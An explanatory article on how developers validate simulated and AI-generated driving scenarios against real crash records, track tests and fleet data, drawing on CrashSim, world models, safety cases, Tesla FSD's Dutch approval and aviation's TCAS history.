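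Using several measures makes it harder for errors to cancel out. A generator with too many rear-end crashes and too few at junctions could have the right overall crash rate. Speeds and distances are useful because every minute of traffic supplies them. Crashes matter most but are rare. Near misses are more common than crashes and resemble them more than ordinary driving does. NeuralNDE is now mainly of historical interest because newer generators also produce sensor data and create hazards on purpose, but its list of comparisons is still a good starting point.

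Total variation distance is one measure of the mismatch between the generated data and the records. For crash types, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between each type's share in the records and its share in the generated data.

| Crash type | Recorded | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 40% | 35% |
| Lane change | 15% | 25% |
| Junction | 30% | 27% |
| Oncoming vehicle | 5% | 4% |
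| Other | 10% | 9% |

The differences add up to 20 percentage points, and the distance is half that, or 0.10. 10% of the generated crashes would have to be of a different type for the columns to match.

*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) compares generated crashes with real ones. Its system, CrashSim, turns recordings of ordinary city traffic into crashes. An AI model that can interpret images picks a vehicle that could plausibly cause a collision. CrashSim then finds a similar real crash in a small library and uses it to guide how the vehicles move. The total variation distance between the generated and real distributions of five broad crash types was 0.093. CrashSim produced too many lane-change crashes because the original recordings contained many vehicles in adjacent lanes.

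The researchers also compared the last seconds before impact. In real crashes, drivers typically braked harder as the collision approached. CrashSim reproduced this, but in two older generators the other vehicles mostly accelerated into the car under test. Such crashes are physically possible, but a driver who never brakes makes the test harder than most real crashes. Emergency reactions took up 32% of the sequence in real crashes, 22% in CrashSim's, and 12% in CrashSim's without the library of real crashes.

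CrashSim's close match on crash types is weaker evidence than it looks, because the image model's instructions include real crash statistics, the same kind of data the researchers used to judge the output. When they removed that model, the distance from the real statistics rose from 0.093 to 0.281. This shows that the system can follow statistics in its instructions. Comparing its output with crashes from another country or a later period would better test whether it can predict them.

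Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to build a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near misses, and ran five driving programs on it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the best and worst programs was 0.58, compared with 0.08 on the original recordings. The larger gap makes the set useful for comparing programs, but it doesn't show that the set is realistic, because absurd scenarios could separate the programs just as well.

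Matching each quantity separately can also leave a serious error undetected. This invented example has 100 recorded and 100 generated cut-ins. Half of the cut-ins in each group have a short gap, and half have a high closing speed.

| | Recorded | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Short gap, high closing speed | 5 | 25 |
| Short gap, low closing speed | 45 | 25 |
| Long gap, high closing speed | 45 | 25 |
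| Long gap, low closing speed | 5 | 25 |

The generator produces the most dangerous combination of gap and speed five times too often, but a developer who compared gaps and speeds separately would find a perfect match. Developers can overproduce hazards deliberately and correct for it with exposure weights, but they can't correct for an excess they don't know about. Comparing combinations takes more records, because each combination needs enough cases of its own.

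### Coverage of recorded hazards

A generator can match the recorded distribution well and still never produce one kind of hazard. If the generator in the crash-type table never produced an oncoming vehicle but matched the proportions of everything else, its distance would be 0.05. This is better than the 0.10 of the generator that does produce them, even though head-on crashes are often severe. The developer therefore also has to check whether the generator can produce each recorded kind of hazard.

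Suppose investigators have sorted their records into 40 kinds of hazard, and the generator can reproduce 34. Its coverage is 34/40 = 85%. But the six missing kinds account for 30% of the recorded injuries, so its coverage weighted by injury is only 70%. The general formula is

weighted coverage = total weight of the kinds reproduced / total weight of all recorded kinds.

The result is 85% if every kind of hazard has a weight of 1, and 70% if each kind is weighted by the number of injuries it causes. The second figure is lower because the six kinds that the generator cannot reproduce cause, on average, nearly two and a half times as many injuries as the kinds it can.

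The weighted figure can depend heavily on a few events. Suppose the records contain 1,000 injuries, and the kinds of hazard missing from the generated data account for 300 of them, so coverage is 70%. If 60 of those 300 injuries came from a single bus crash, coverage without that crash would be 700/940, or 74.5%. Weighting by injury also ignores hazards that haven't hurt anyone yet, such as Waymo's cars driving past stopped school buses. It is better to report both the weighted and unweighted percentages and name the missing kinds.

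Either percentage depends on what counts as reproducing a hazard. A generated cut-in at 40 metres doesn't cover a recorded group with gaps of 8 to 12 metres. The developer should decide beforehand how closely the speeds, gaps and timing must match. They also have to search properly before calling a hazard missing. If 3,000 randomly generated scenarios contain no example of it, the developer can be 95% confident that the generator produces it in less than about 1 in 1,000 scenarios, but a search aimed at that hazard might still find it.

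### The EU's two-sided rule

Comparing generated scenarios with records also reveals hazards that are not in the records. The European Commission's 2022 regulation (Annex III, Part 1, Appendix 1, point 5) requires the manufacturer to support the assumptions behind its scenarios with evidence such as "real-world accidentology", the study of how accidents happen. But the values in critical scenarios "shouldn't be limited to values already observed in documented data bases".

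If a recorded hazard is missing from the generated data, that counts against the generator, because the event has happened and could happen again. A generated hazard with no matching record may be an error by the generator, but the records may also be incomplete, so the manufacturer has to support the scenario in some other way. For example, if the shortest recorded gap is 8 metres, a generated cut-in at 6 metres is still a reasonable test, because a careless driver could cut in that closely.

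This rule is especially sensible for automated vehicles. Cruise could hardly have learned from a generator restricted to records of human crashes that its car might start driving again after hitting a pedestrian.

Under the rule, the manufacturer "shall" provide evidence for its assumptions, but the values "should" go beyond the databases, which reads more like advice. The European Commission is stricter elsewhere in the same part of the annex, where it requires manufacturers to generate scenarios for reasonably foreseeable critical situations that it hasn't listed, including failures of remote assistance, and to document how they did so. The appendix lets manufacturers derive scenarios from expert knowledge as well as data, and lists objects and events to consider, such as animals, debris and shopping carts in the lane. The Commission's March 2026 amendment left all of this unchanged.

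### The same event, recorded and generated

A car may respond to a realistic generated event differently from how it would on the road. A developer can check for this with a paired test, in which it recreates an event that one of its cars met, such as another vehicle cutting in, runs the same software on the copy, and compares the two responses. This is possible mainly with a company's own recordings, because most crash records contain no sensor data and no response from an automated system.

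Raquel Urtasun, the founder of the self-driving truck company Waabi, considers this approach far better than comparing distributions. In *Simulator realism*, Urtasun (2025) gives the example of a car that brakes hard equally often in simulation and on the road, but for different reasons. In simulation it falsely detects pedestrians in crowded scenes, and on the road it falsely detects pieces of shredded tyre. The totals match even though the simulator doesn't reproduce the real fault.

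Waabi rebuilt real drives in its simulator, compared the paths that its vehicle took in each, and reported a realism score of 99.7%. The formula is

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100.

Urtasun doesn't say what the distance is relative to. If it is relative to the distance driven, a 0.3% error over ten seconds at 30 metres per second would be 0.9 metres, nearly half of the 2 metres to spare in the dry-road cut-in at 10 metres.

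An average can also be high when one match is very bad. If 99 pairs of drives matched perfectly and one scored 70%, the average would still be 99.7%. The five examples Waabi shows score between 99.0% and 99.8%, and all are routine manoeuvres such as changing lanes for merging traffic. The score is encouraging for ordinary driving, but an assessor would want a separate one for hazards. Even when the paths match, the software may have relied on different parts of the scene, as Safaei and colleagues found with synthetic images.

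### What is left for experts

After these checks, some generated hazards will obey physics but match no record, and people have to judge whether they are believable. This is harder than judging scenarios that come from records, because there is no original report to consider. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) describes a system for the simpler task, which turned crash reports into simulations, including a head-on collision at the apex of a curve. Human assessors largely supported its automatic detection of failures.

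Experts may also reject a scenario simply because they have never seen anything like it. One way to measure this is to mix real events with the generated ones and show them all in the same style. If reviewers call 20% of the generated events and 15% of the real ones implausible, most of their objections to the generated events probably come from their own expectations.

The review should happen before anyone runs the driving system on the scenarios. Otherwise a developer could be tempted to accept the strange scenarios that its car passes and dismiss those it fails as unrealistic.

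### What learned world models generate

World models make these checks harder because they can generate far more than any database contains. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, which it adapted from Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Waymo's model generates camera images and matching lidar data. Engineers can control how the car drives and where the roads and other road users are, and they can change the weather or time of day by typing instructions. The model can also convert dashcam video into the data a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

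Because Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos, the model can generate scenes beyond what Waymo's fleet has encountered. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, and a flooded street with floating furniture. This helps because some hazards are too rare for any fleet to record often. But a generated lidar scan of a tornado is very hard to check, because there may be no real scan to compare it with.

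Waymo published no validation figures with the announcement. The company said its internal benchmarks show "the highest level of realism to date", according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). It also pointed to its safety record, which is good evidence of how its cars drive on ordinary streets, but not of whether the model depicts rare events correctly. Waymo may have much better evidence that it hasn't released.

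Two prominent safety researchers told Axios they were worried about relying on simulated data. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, called using it both to build and to validate world models "the ultimate in hubris". Phil Koopman asked where the ground truth was if AI was talking to AI. Checking generated data against held-back records of real events is the best available answer to both concerns, but it works only for the kinds of events in those records.

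Other developers have published more, though mostly about the quality of the output. *HelloWorld* (2026), released in September, presents a model that generates seven camera views and lidar data. The paper evaluates the video's appearance, how well it follows instructions, whether the camera views agree, and whether quality holds up over repeated generation. A simulator needs these qualities, but none of these tests compares the output with hazard records.

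NVIDIA trained OmniDreams on about 21,000 hours of driving in 15 countries. It held back 5,000 clips for evaluation and deliberately included rare conditions such as snow, fog and accident scenes among them. OmniDreams generates only the camera images, while other programs move the car and the traffic. NVIDIA could therefore replace the source of the images without changing the rest of the simulation.

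*NVIDIA OmniDreams* ran four driving systems through 501 recorded scenes, once with the OmniDreams model and once with NuRec, an existing simulator that reconstructs each scene from the original recording. The systems ranked in the same order both times. The paper presents this as direct evidence that the model is a faithful proxy for the real world when developers compare driving systems.

That conclusion is too strong. Four systems can finish in 24 different orders, so the agreement is unlikely to be pure luck. However, three of the four were the same system with four, two or one cameras, and almost any decent simulator would probably rank them in that order. The winner was a system that NVIDIA built from OmniDreams. NuRec is also a simulator, so the experiment contains no real outcomes. Even a correct ranking wouldn't establish how often a system fails. If four systems really failed in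 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% of scenes, a simulator that reported a tenth of each rate would still rank them perfectly.

### When the car leaves the recorded path

In this experiment, NVIDIA counted a collision or a departure from the road only if it happened within 4 metres of the original car's path. NuRec is a good reference close to that path, where it has real images to work from. But a car that changes lanes to avoid the van moves about 3.5 metres sideways, almost to the limit.

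NVIDIA measured how realistic the videos looked further from the recorded path. NuRec's images deteriorated rapidly with distance, while those from OmniDreams deteriorated much less. Waymo makes a similar claim for its own model but gives no figures. Good images far from the recorded path are an advantage, but they don't show that the simulated events are right.

Once the system under test brakes later than the original driver did, the recording no longer shows what the car's sensors would detect or how the van's driver would respond. A model can therefore reproduce the whole original drive correctly and still be wrong about what happens when the car brakes later.

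People nearly always brake when a gap is closing fast, so in most recordings the gap soon opens again. A world model trained on these recordings might learn this pattern and open the gap even when the system under test hasn't braked. The model would match the recordings well, but the system would pass a test in which it should have crashed. More generally, Oefinger and colleagues explain that a world model learns what happens after the actions that drivers took in its training data, so the data don't support its predictions for actions that drivers rarely or never took. The problem is less severe for a simulator that reconstructs a recorded scene, because engineers can compare at least part of the simulator's output with the recording.

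Errors also grow with time. The car's average distance from the commanded path stayed within 1.8 metres, half the width of an American lane, for 1.6 seconds in Vista and 3.2 seconds in Epona. When the van cuts in 24 metres ahead, the car has three seconds before a collision, so Vista would exceed that 1.8-metre limit about halfway through. Even an error just inside the limit would use up most of the 2-metre margin in the shorter cut-in. These figures measure only how well the models followed commands, not how closely the car's motion matched that of a real car.

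Oefinger and colleagues propose that a world model should pass through five levels before anyone accepts its results as evidence.

| Level | What the developer must show |
|---|---|
| 0 | The generated video looks realistic and stays stable |
| 1 | Different actions by the car lead to suitably different outcomes |
| 2 | The model is valid within stated limits and rejects tests outside them |
| 3 | Engineers can tell the model's errors from the driving system's |
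| 4 | Results in the model predict results in reality, within the stated limits |

Vista and Epona both reached level 1, and the researchers tested only one part of level 2, how long the models follow commands. They say that no general method yet exists for defining a world model's limits and reliably detecting when a test falls outside them. They present the levels as a first proposal and haven't established that passing all five would be enough.

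To check a world model's predictions about actions the recorded car didn't take, a developer needs real outcomes for different actions in the same situation. A track crew could stage one cut-in several times, with the car braking early, braking late or steering away, and compare each result with the model's prediction. A company with a large fleet could also search its logs for similar cut-ins where the cars responded differently. With either method, cases such as braking late for a van in heavy rain will be among the last that developers can check.

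## What makes the supporting evidence adequate

Whether evidence is adequate depends on the claim it supports. A developer with no real data on late braking in heavy rain can't show that its car handles every cut-in on a wet motorway, but it may have enough evidence to show that last week's software update didn't make the car worse at handling ordinary cut-ins. Lambertenghi and colleagues apply the same principle to physical tests and recorded data.

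### Four uses of simulation

| Use | Example of a claim | What it needs besides simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding failures | The software has this fault | Confirmation from the code, a driving log or a track run |
| Comparing versions | The new version handles cut-ins no worse than the old one | Evidence that the simulator's errors don't favour either version |
| Giving a verdict | The car avoids the van in this scenario | Validation in similar conditions, and a safety margin |
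| Estimating risk | The car crashes in at most one cut-in per million | Real outcomes, the frequency of each kind of cut-in, and a limit on what the simulator gets wrong |

Using a simulator to find failures requires the least supporting evidence. If 55 of 60 simulated collisions turn out to be simulator errors, the developer has still found five real faults. Zhang, in *Simulation Verification & Validation*, describes simulation as a filter that picks a small number of interesting scenarios for physical testing. But a scenario never reaches the track if the simulator wrongly shows the system passing it. Testers can guard against this by also track-testing some scenarios that the system passed in simulation, as the researchers with the Lincoln did.

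A simulator's errors don't always cancel out when two versions of the software are compared in it. In the earlier example of late camera images, the car passed in simulation whether its software braked hard 1.5 or 1.05 seconds before a collision, but on the road only the software that braked earlier avoided the van. If an update changed the setting from 1.5 to 1.05 seconds, a developer who compared only the simulated pass/fail results would see no difference. Comparing how far from the van the simulated car finished would have given a warning.

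For a verdict on a single scenario, the simulator has to be accurate in absolute terms, and the developer has to add a margin, such as the 2.2 metres calculated for the braking model. Estimating risk is harder still. Even if the verdict on every simulated cut-in is correct, the developer also needs to know how often drivers meet each kind, and needs real outcomes to correct the simulated average. A simulator can be good enough for the first three uses and still be a poor basis for a crash rate.

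### A safety case for the motorway cut-in

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car will crash in no more than one in a million cut-ins on motorways, by day or night, on dry or wet roads, at up to 120 km/h. The manufacturer has calculated that careful human drivers crash at about this rate. A short safety case, with invented figures, might look like this.

| Step | What the manufacturer argues | A finding that would defeat the step |
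|---|---|---|
| Claim | One crash per million cut-ins is a fair benchmark | The benchmark includes city streets, where crashes are more common |
| Simulated results | The car avoids the van by the required margin in every avoidable case | A crash at a gap between two of the tested values |
| Validation tests | Track results match predictions that the manufacturer submitted beforehand | An error larger than the agreed tolerance |
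| Hazard records | The scenarios cover every kind of cut-in in the held-back records | A recorded cut-in by a motorcycle that the generator can't produce |
| Road tests | Cut-ins in traffic are about as frequent and as severe as the estimate assumes | Short gaps on wet roads are five times as common as assumed |
| Monitoring | Near misses after release stay below a stated rate | A cluster of near misses, or a crash of a kind the argument had ruled out |

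Writing down in advance which findings would defeat a step in the argument makes them harder to explain away later. If a step is defeated, the argument no longer supports the claim, but this doesn't prove that the car is dangerous. The manufacturer can then repair the car, collect better evidence or claim less.

Steps that each look sound can also fail to fit together. The braking model was valid for closing speeds up to 12 metres per second. If a van joins the motorway at 60 km/h and cuts in front of a car doing 120 km/h, the closing speed is almost 17 metres per second. The claim covers this situation even though the validation tests don't. The manufacturer could run track tests at higher speeds or limit the car to 100 km/h, which would reduce the closing speed with that van to about 11 metres per second.

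UL 4600, a voluntary standard that the American organisation UL first published in 2020, requires arguments of this kind. It applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision, and Phil Koopman was its principal author. The developer has to state its claims, explain why the evidence supports them, and work through long lists of hazards and common mistakes, giving reasons for anything it leaves out. A developer that relies on simulation also has to argue that the simulator is good enough for that purpose. The standard does not set a mileage, particular track tests or a pass mark for safe driving.

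UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case. For the cut-in, an indicator might be how often the car ends up less than 2.2 metres from a vehicle on a wet road. If the safety case predicts this once in 10,000 cut-ins and the fleet records it ten times as often, part of the argument is wrong, even if nobody has crashed.

UL 4600's flexibility suits a technology that changes quickly, but it leaves much to the assessor's judgment. A developer could address every item on the standard's lists with a weak argument. The standard therefore requires an independent assessment, though the assessor doesn't have to be a public authority or publish anything.

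### Independence, coverage and uncertainty

Evidence from several sources is much stronger if the sources are unlikely to share the same error. Suppose simulation and a track test would each miss a dangerous braking fault 20% of the time. If they miss it for unrelated reasons, both will miss it only 4% of the time. But if the track's spray nozzles produce too little water and engineers adjusted the simulated rain to match them, both could miss the fault for the same reason. The chance that both miss it could then be as high as 20%, the same as with one test alone.

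The pieces of evidence can't be completely independent, because they are all about the same car and mostly come from the same company. Complete independence isn't always desirable either, since a paired test works by linking a simulated result to a real one. A reviewer should ask which single mistake could have made several results look better than they were. In the cut-in example, the most likely mistakes are in the wet-road measurements and the definition of a near miss.

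Coverage of the operational design domain (ODD) is easier to check if the manufacturer sets out its evidence by condition.

| Condition | Simulated cut-ins | Track cut-ins | Cut-ins in road tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 480 | 20 | 9,000 |
| Dry, night | 480 | 10 | 2,500 |
| Wet, day | 480 | 10 | 400 |
| Wet, night | 480 | 0 | 30 |

Only 30 of the 11,930 cut-ins in road tests happened on wet roads at night. Requiring equal numbers in every row would be wasteful, because the braking results from wet days should also apply at night. The camera results may not, since headlights reflect off a wet road. So the manufacturer needs some physical evidence about detection on wet nights, or it should leave wet nights out of its ODD for now.

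The third condition is that the manufacturer states the uncertainty of its conclusion as well as of each measurement. Reporting 95% confidence in every step doesn't establish 95% confidence in the conclusion. If the safety case needs all six steps to hold, and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. That chance could be as low as 5% if the errors always occur together, or as high as 30% if no two ever do.

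These figures for whole steps would mostly be judgements. A reviewer may reasonably distrust them, but leaving them out doesn't reduce the uncertainty. A statement such as "we think there is a one-in-ten chance that our wet-road data are unrepresentative" is more useful than a crash rate printed to three decimal places.

The fourth condition is that outsiders have access to the evidence, because they can't check any of this without it. A dispute over Tesla's driver-assistance system has made this access a current political issue in Europe.

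### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Despite its name, FSD assists a human driver, who must watch the road and remains responsible. It doesn't meet all the existing rules for driver assistance, so Tesla needed an exemption. According to Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, an applicant for such an exemption must show that the new technology is at least as safe as it would have to be under the current rules. The Dutch approval is provisional, and an EU-wide one needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population.

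RDW and Tesla describe track tests, road tests and fleet statistics as the main evidence and say little about simulation. The problem of access is the same for all these kinds of evidence.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports that the regulator's staff spent more than 3,000 hours on tests, made over 1,000 test runs on tracks and public roads, and used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with FSD in Europe. They compared FSD test cars with recent Teslas that didn't have the system, and RDW's own data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. After approval, RDW increased Tesla's reporting from yearly to monthly. By June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without what RDW called "any relevant incidents".

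RDW has not released the test results. In April, RDW said strict monitoring of the driver made FSD safer than other driver-assistance systems, but by June it was describing FSD as "at least as safe". It published no data for either statement. According to Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret*, RDW said it had to protect the manufacturer's commercial secrets. Tesla had pressed for confidentiality since late 2024, and in April 2025 a Tesla representative told RDW that the company couldn't provide more information until confidentiality was settled. RDW said it makes its own decisions about what to withhold. Oliver Carsten, a transport-safety professor who has helped write European rules on automated driving, saw no reason to keep the details of the testing secret.

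Some figures Tesla sent to regulators were misleading. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* (2026) reported that Tesla claimed, in a presentation for Swedish officials, that cars using FSD travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. Researchers objected that Tesla had compared its own airbag crashes with a national rate that included much milder ones, and its fairly new cars with an older national fleet. RDW replied that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics" and carries out its own tests. Tesla didn't answer Reuters' questions.

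Tesla's more detailed evidence shows a smaller advantage. *Article 39*, a dashboard that Tesla shared with regulators in April and published in September, compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. In North America, cars using FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, so they went about 1.7 to 3.2 times as far between them, not seven times. Tesla gives confidence intervals and acknowledges that its fleet comparisons don't control for traffic, weather or time of day. If drivers turn the system on mainly when driving is easy, FSD will look safer than it is.

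These results describe a car and a supervising human together, so they can't show how safely the software would drive alone. They also come from American versions of the software, which RDW says are not comparable with the European version. There is much less evidence from Europe. Tesla's engineering fleet drove 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision that the company attributed to FSD. At the rates Tesla gives for its manually driven cars with active safety features in North America, that distance would produce only 0.2 to 0.8 major collisions, so a record with none would be expected whether or not FSD makes driving safer.

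Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026) reports that seven traffic-safety researchers also considered the European sample too small to compare crash rates. Tesla had instead used measures such as hard braking, honking and indicator use. The researchers thought hard braking could be a reasonable proxy for danger but considered honking and indicator use poor ones. They also objected that the test cars had been driven by professionals who know the system well. The investigation also found that Tesla had repeatedly tried to make the Dutch review less intensive. RDW said that contact with a manufacturer is routine and doesn't compromise its independence.

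Newer figures from ordinary European drivers are better evidence. Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote* reports that Tesla announced on 1 September that FSD had 4.1 times fewer collisions than manual driving in five countries. The FSD cars had 12 collisions and the manually driven ones 627. Because 12 is such a small number, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2.3 to 8, allowing only for chance. Even 2.3 would be a substantial improvement, but this range doesn't account for drivers choosing when to use the system.

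RDW may well have reached the right conclusion. It had access to Tesla's data, audited them and did far more testing than the minimum one might expect for a driver-assistance system. But an outsider can't tell whether its 1,000 runs included enough wet nights, or how many runs the system failed. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) told ministers that there was no public evidence to support RDW's claim about road safety.

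There is a reasonable argument for some secrecy, since manufacturers may give a regulator less information if they expect competitors to read it. That would justify withholding software designs and raw sensor data. A table of test conditions, numbers of runs and failures seems much less likely to help a competitor copy the system. If even that is too sensitive, a regulator could let outside researchers examine the data under a confidentiality agreement and publish their conclusions. It helps that regulators in other countries have received some of the Dutch material, but the people who share the road with these cars still cannot check the result themselves.

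EU members may vote on 15 December on whether to authorise Tesla's assisted driving system. France objected in July to the system's speeding and driver monitoring but now plans to vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

### How aviation tests collision avoidance

Aviation has combined simulation with real evidence for much longer. Most airliners carry TCAS II, which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. If a collision looks possible within about half a minute, it tells the pilots to climb or descend. When both aircraft have the system, the units coordinate so that one tells its crew to climb and the other tells its crew to descend.

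Engineers cannot test collision avoidance by putting airliners on collision courses thousands of times, so they simulate encounters based on radar records. They pick out pairs of aircraft that passed fairly close to each other and fit a statistical model to their heights, speeds, turns and rates of climb, including how these vary together. The model can then generate millions of new encounters with realistic combinations of movements, including near collisions that are too rare to appear often in the records. MIT Lincoln Laboratory has built such models from radar data covering much of the United States.

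Engineers simulate every encounter with and without the collision-avoidance system. They count near mid-air collisions, usually defined as aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The main result is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = near collisions with the system / near collisions without it.

Suppose 1,000 simulated encounters would end in a near collision without the system. With it, 80 of them still do, and the system's instructions cause 20 near collisions in other encounters. The risk ratio is (80 + 20) / 1,000 = 0.1, a 90% reduction. Engineers report the 20 separately because a system that creates new dangers needs closer examination, even if it prevents many more. As with cars, rerunning only recorded collisions would never reveal these 20 near collisions.

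Next, crews flight-test the system in planned encounters with a safe separation built in, using real transponders, antennas and cockpit displays. These flights are far too few to estimate a collision rate, but they can show whether the equipment tracks other aircraft and issues instructions as the simulation predicted. Once the system is in service, ground stations record many of its instructions, and investigators can compare them with what the pilots did.

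On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. An air traffic controller had told the Tupolev's crew to descend. TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, then issued an instruction to climb to the Tupolev's crew and an instruction to descend to the Boeing's crew. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

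TCAS II version 7.0, then in use, could reverse its instructions if an encounter worsened. A reversal here would have told the Boeing to climb. But the logic could fail to reverse when two aircraft climbed or descended together while staying within about 100 feet of each other vertically. In a similar case in January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction instead of TCAS.

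EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, had identified this flaw and proposed a change before the Überlingen collision made it notorious. The reversal logic was a last defence that failed, but German investigators blamed the collision mainly on the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's decision to descend against the TCAS instruction, along with unclear rules about which instruction takes priority.

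Simulations in which every pilot obeys TCAS can't test this defence, however many encounters they include. The radar records might supply realistic flight paths, but the engineers also have to model how crews respond. A standard assumption is that pilots begin to follow a new instruction within five seconds. Real events showed that a crew might do the opposite, so the simulations had to include such crews. EUROCONTROL's later analysis indicated that its revised logic would have prevented the Überlingen collision if the Boeing's crew had followed the reversed instruction and the Tupolev had kept descending.

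The revised logic became part of version 7.1, which checks whether an aircraft is following its instruction and can reverse both instructions if it isn't. Standards bodies published it in 2008. The EU required it in new aircraft from March 2012 and in existing ones from December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision. Even when monitoring reveals a fault quickly, people can remain exposed to it for years before the fix is installed.

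Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS II by hand, but a computer calculates the logic of the newer ACAS X family by comparing the expected penalties for possible instructions in a model of how aircraft move. Independent testing is more important for ACAS X because logic optimised for one model may rely on that model's errors. Developers therefore also evaluated it on encounters from other models and on real events in which TCAS had issued instructions, and they began flight tests in 2013.

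Road developers can copy this sequence, but they can't expect equally strong results. A typical aircraft encounter involves two aircraft that radar has tracked throughout, while a cut-in may involve a dozen road users, some of whom no sensor recorded. Outside bodies also can't examine most driving software the way EUROCONTROL examined TCAS II. The logic of TCAS II is in a published standard, so EUROCONTROL could simulate it, find a weakness and propose a correction without relying on a manufacturer's account.

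### Do a few dozen track tests matter?

A sceptic might say that track tests are little more than a formality, because 30 tests without a crash rule out, with 95% confidence, only crash rates above about 10%. The safety case for the cut-in claimed one crash per million, and another 30 tests, or even 300, would make no practical difference to that estimate.

These tests mainly check the simulator. Zhang separates validating a simulation from testing a driving system, and the two need very different numbers of runs. In the wet cut-in, one test would have been enough to show that the simulator was using dry-road tyre data, because the 4-metre error was about ten times the variation between stops. Thirty tests would measure the average braking error at that speed to within about 0.14 metres, and the manufacturer could then correct thousands of simulated results.

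A small track programme can be very informative about a distance, because every test produces a measurement of it. The same programme can be nearly useless for estimating a crash rate, since crashes are rare and each test records only whether one occurred.

However, the tests must be run in the right conditions. If an error affects only 1% of situations, 30 randomly chosen tests have a 74% chance of missing it. An assessor should instead choose difficult cases, including some that the simulated car passes narrowly, and not reveal the selection to the manufacturer until it has submitted its predictions. Tests chosen this way can't be used to estimate an average crash rate, but randomly chosen tests wouldn't estimate it well either.

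### Monitoring and the public as test subjects

A developer that uses monitoring after release as evidence is partly testing the car on other people. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) makes this criticism of the EU's 2022 rules for automated vehicles. Since no laboratory can fully inspect how such a system will behave in traffic, the rules limit where it operates and rely on scenario tests, road tests and monitoring after release. Eriksson argues that this removes the boundary between testing and deployment and makes the public subjects of a "continuously extended laboratory". The approval process never resolves the uncertainty, and both the technology and the rules keep changing afterwards.

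Tesla's system illustrates this, although it falls under different rules. In November, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reported that RDW had approved a change to how far the European version could exceed speed limits. By then, tens of thousands of drivers had chosen to use the system with its original setting on public roads, among cyclists and pedestrians who had not made that choice.

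Some uncertainty is unavoidable. No developer can drive enough miles before release to measure a death rate, and better simulation won't supply evidence about hazards that nobody has thought of. Waiting until all uncertainty has gone would keep automated cars off the road permanently, which would mean more deaths if they are safer than human drivers. People accept a similar uncertainty with new medicines, whose rarest side effects may appear only after approval, although patients can usually refuse a medicine.

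The best answer to Eriksson is staged deployment, which limits how much harm an undiscovered fault can do. In the earlier example, 1,000 cars each meet ten cut-ins a day, and a fault causes about one crash a day. In a fleet of 50, the same fault would cause about one every 20 days. Waymo took 56 days to finish updating its cars after its monitoring recorded the first known school-bus violation in September 2025. If the developer took equally long to correct the cut-in fault and kept its cars running, the larger fleet would have about 56 crashes and the smaller one about three.

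Faults also take longer to appear in a small fleet, so a developer can't expect to learn much about rare events by staying at the first stage. Fifty cars would need about 600 days to meet 300,000 cut-ins. If none of those led to a crash, the developer could rule out a crash rate above about 10 per million cut-ins, which is still ten times the rate in the safety case. The fleet will always grow before anyone can be certain of the rate, so each expansion also has to rest on the other evidence.

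A rollout's stages can also be based on gaps in the evidence. A manufacturer with only 30 recorded cut-ins on wet nights could begin with dry days, add wet days when track and road results support it, and leave wet nights until last. It would state beforehand which findings would stop the expansion or take cars off the road. Restricting a system to one country is a weaker kind of stage if the fleet there grows without limit. In the Netherlands, nearly 40,000 cars were using FSD about two months after its approval.

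Staging doesn't solve the problem of consent, because nobody asked the pedestrians in the first city for theirs either. Public authorities can give them some say by deciding when a fleet may expand and publishing the incidents and mileage behind that decision. If only the company sees the results and decides when to expand, Eriksson's description is accurate.
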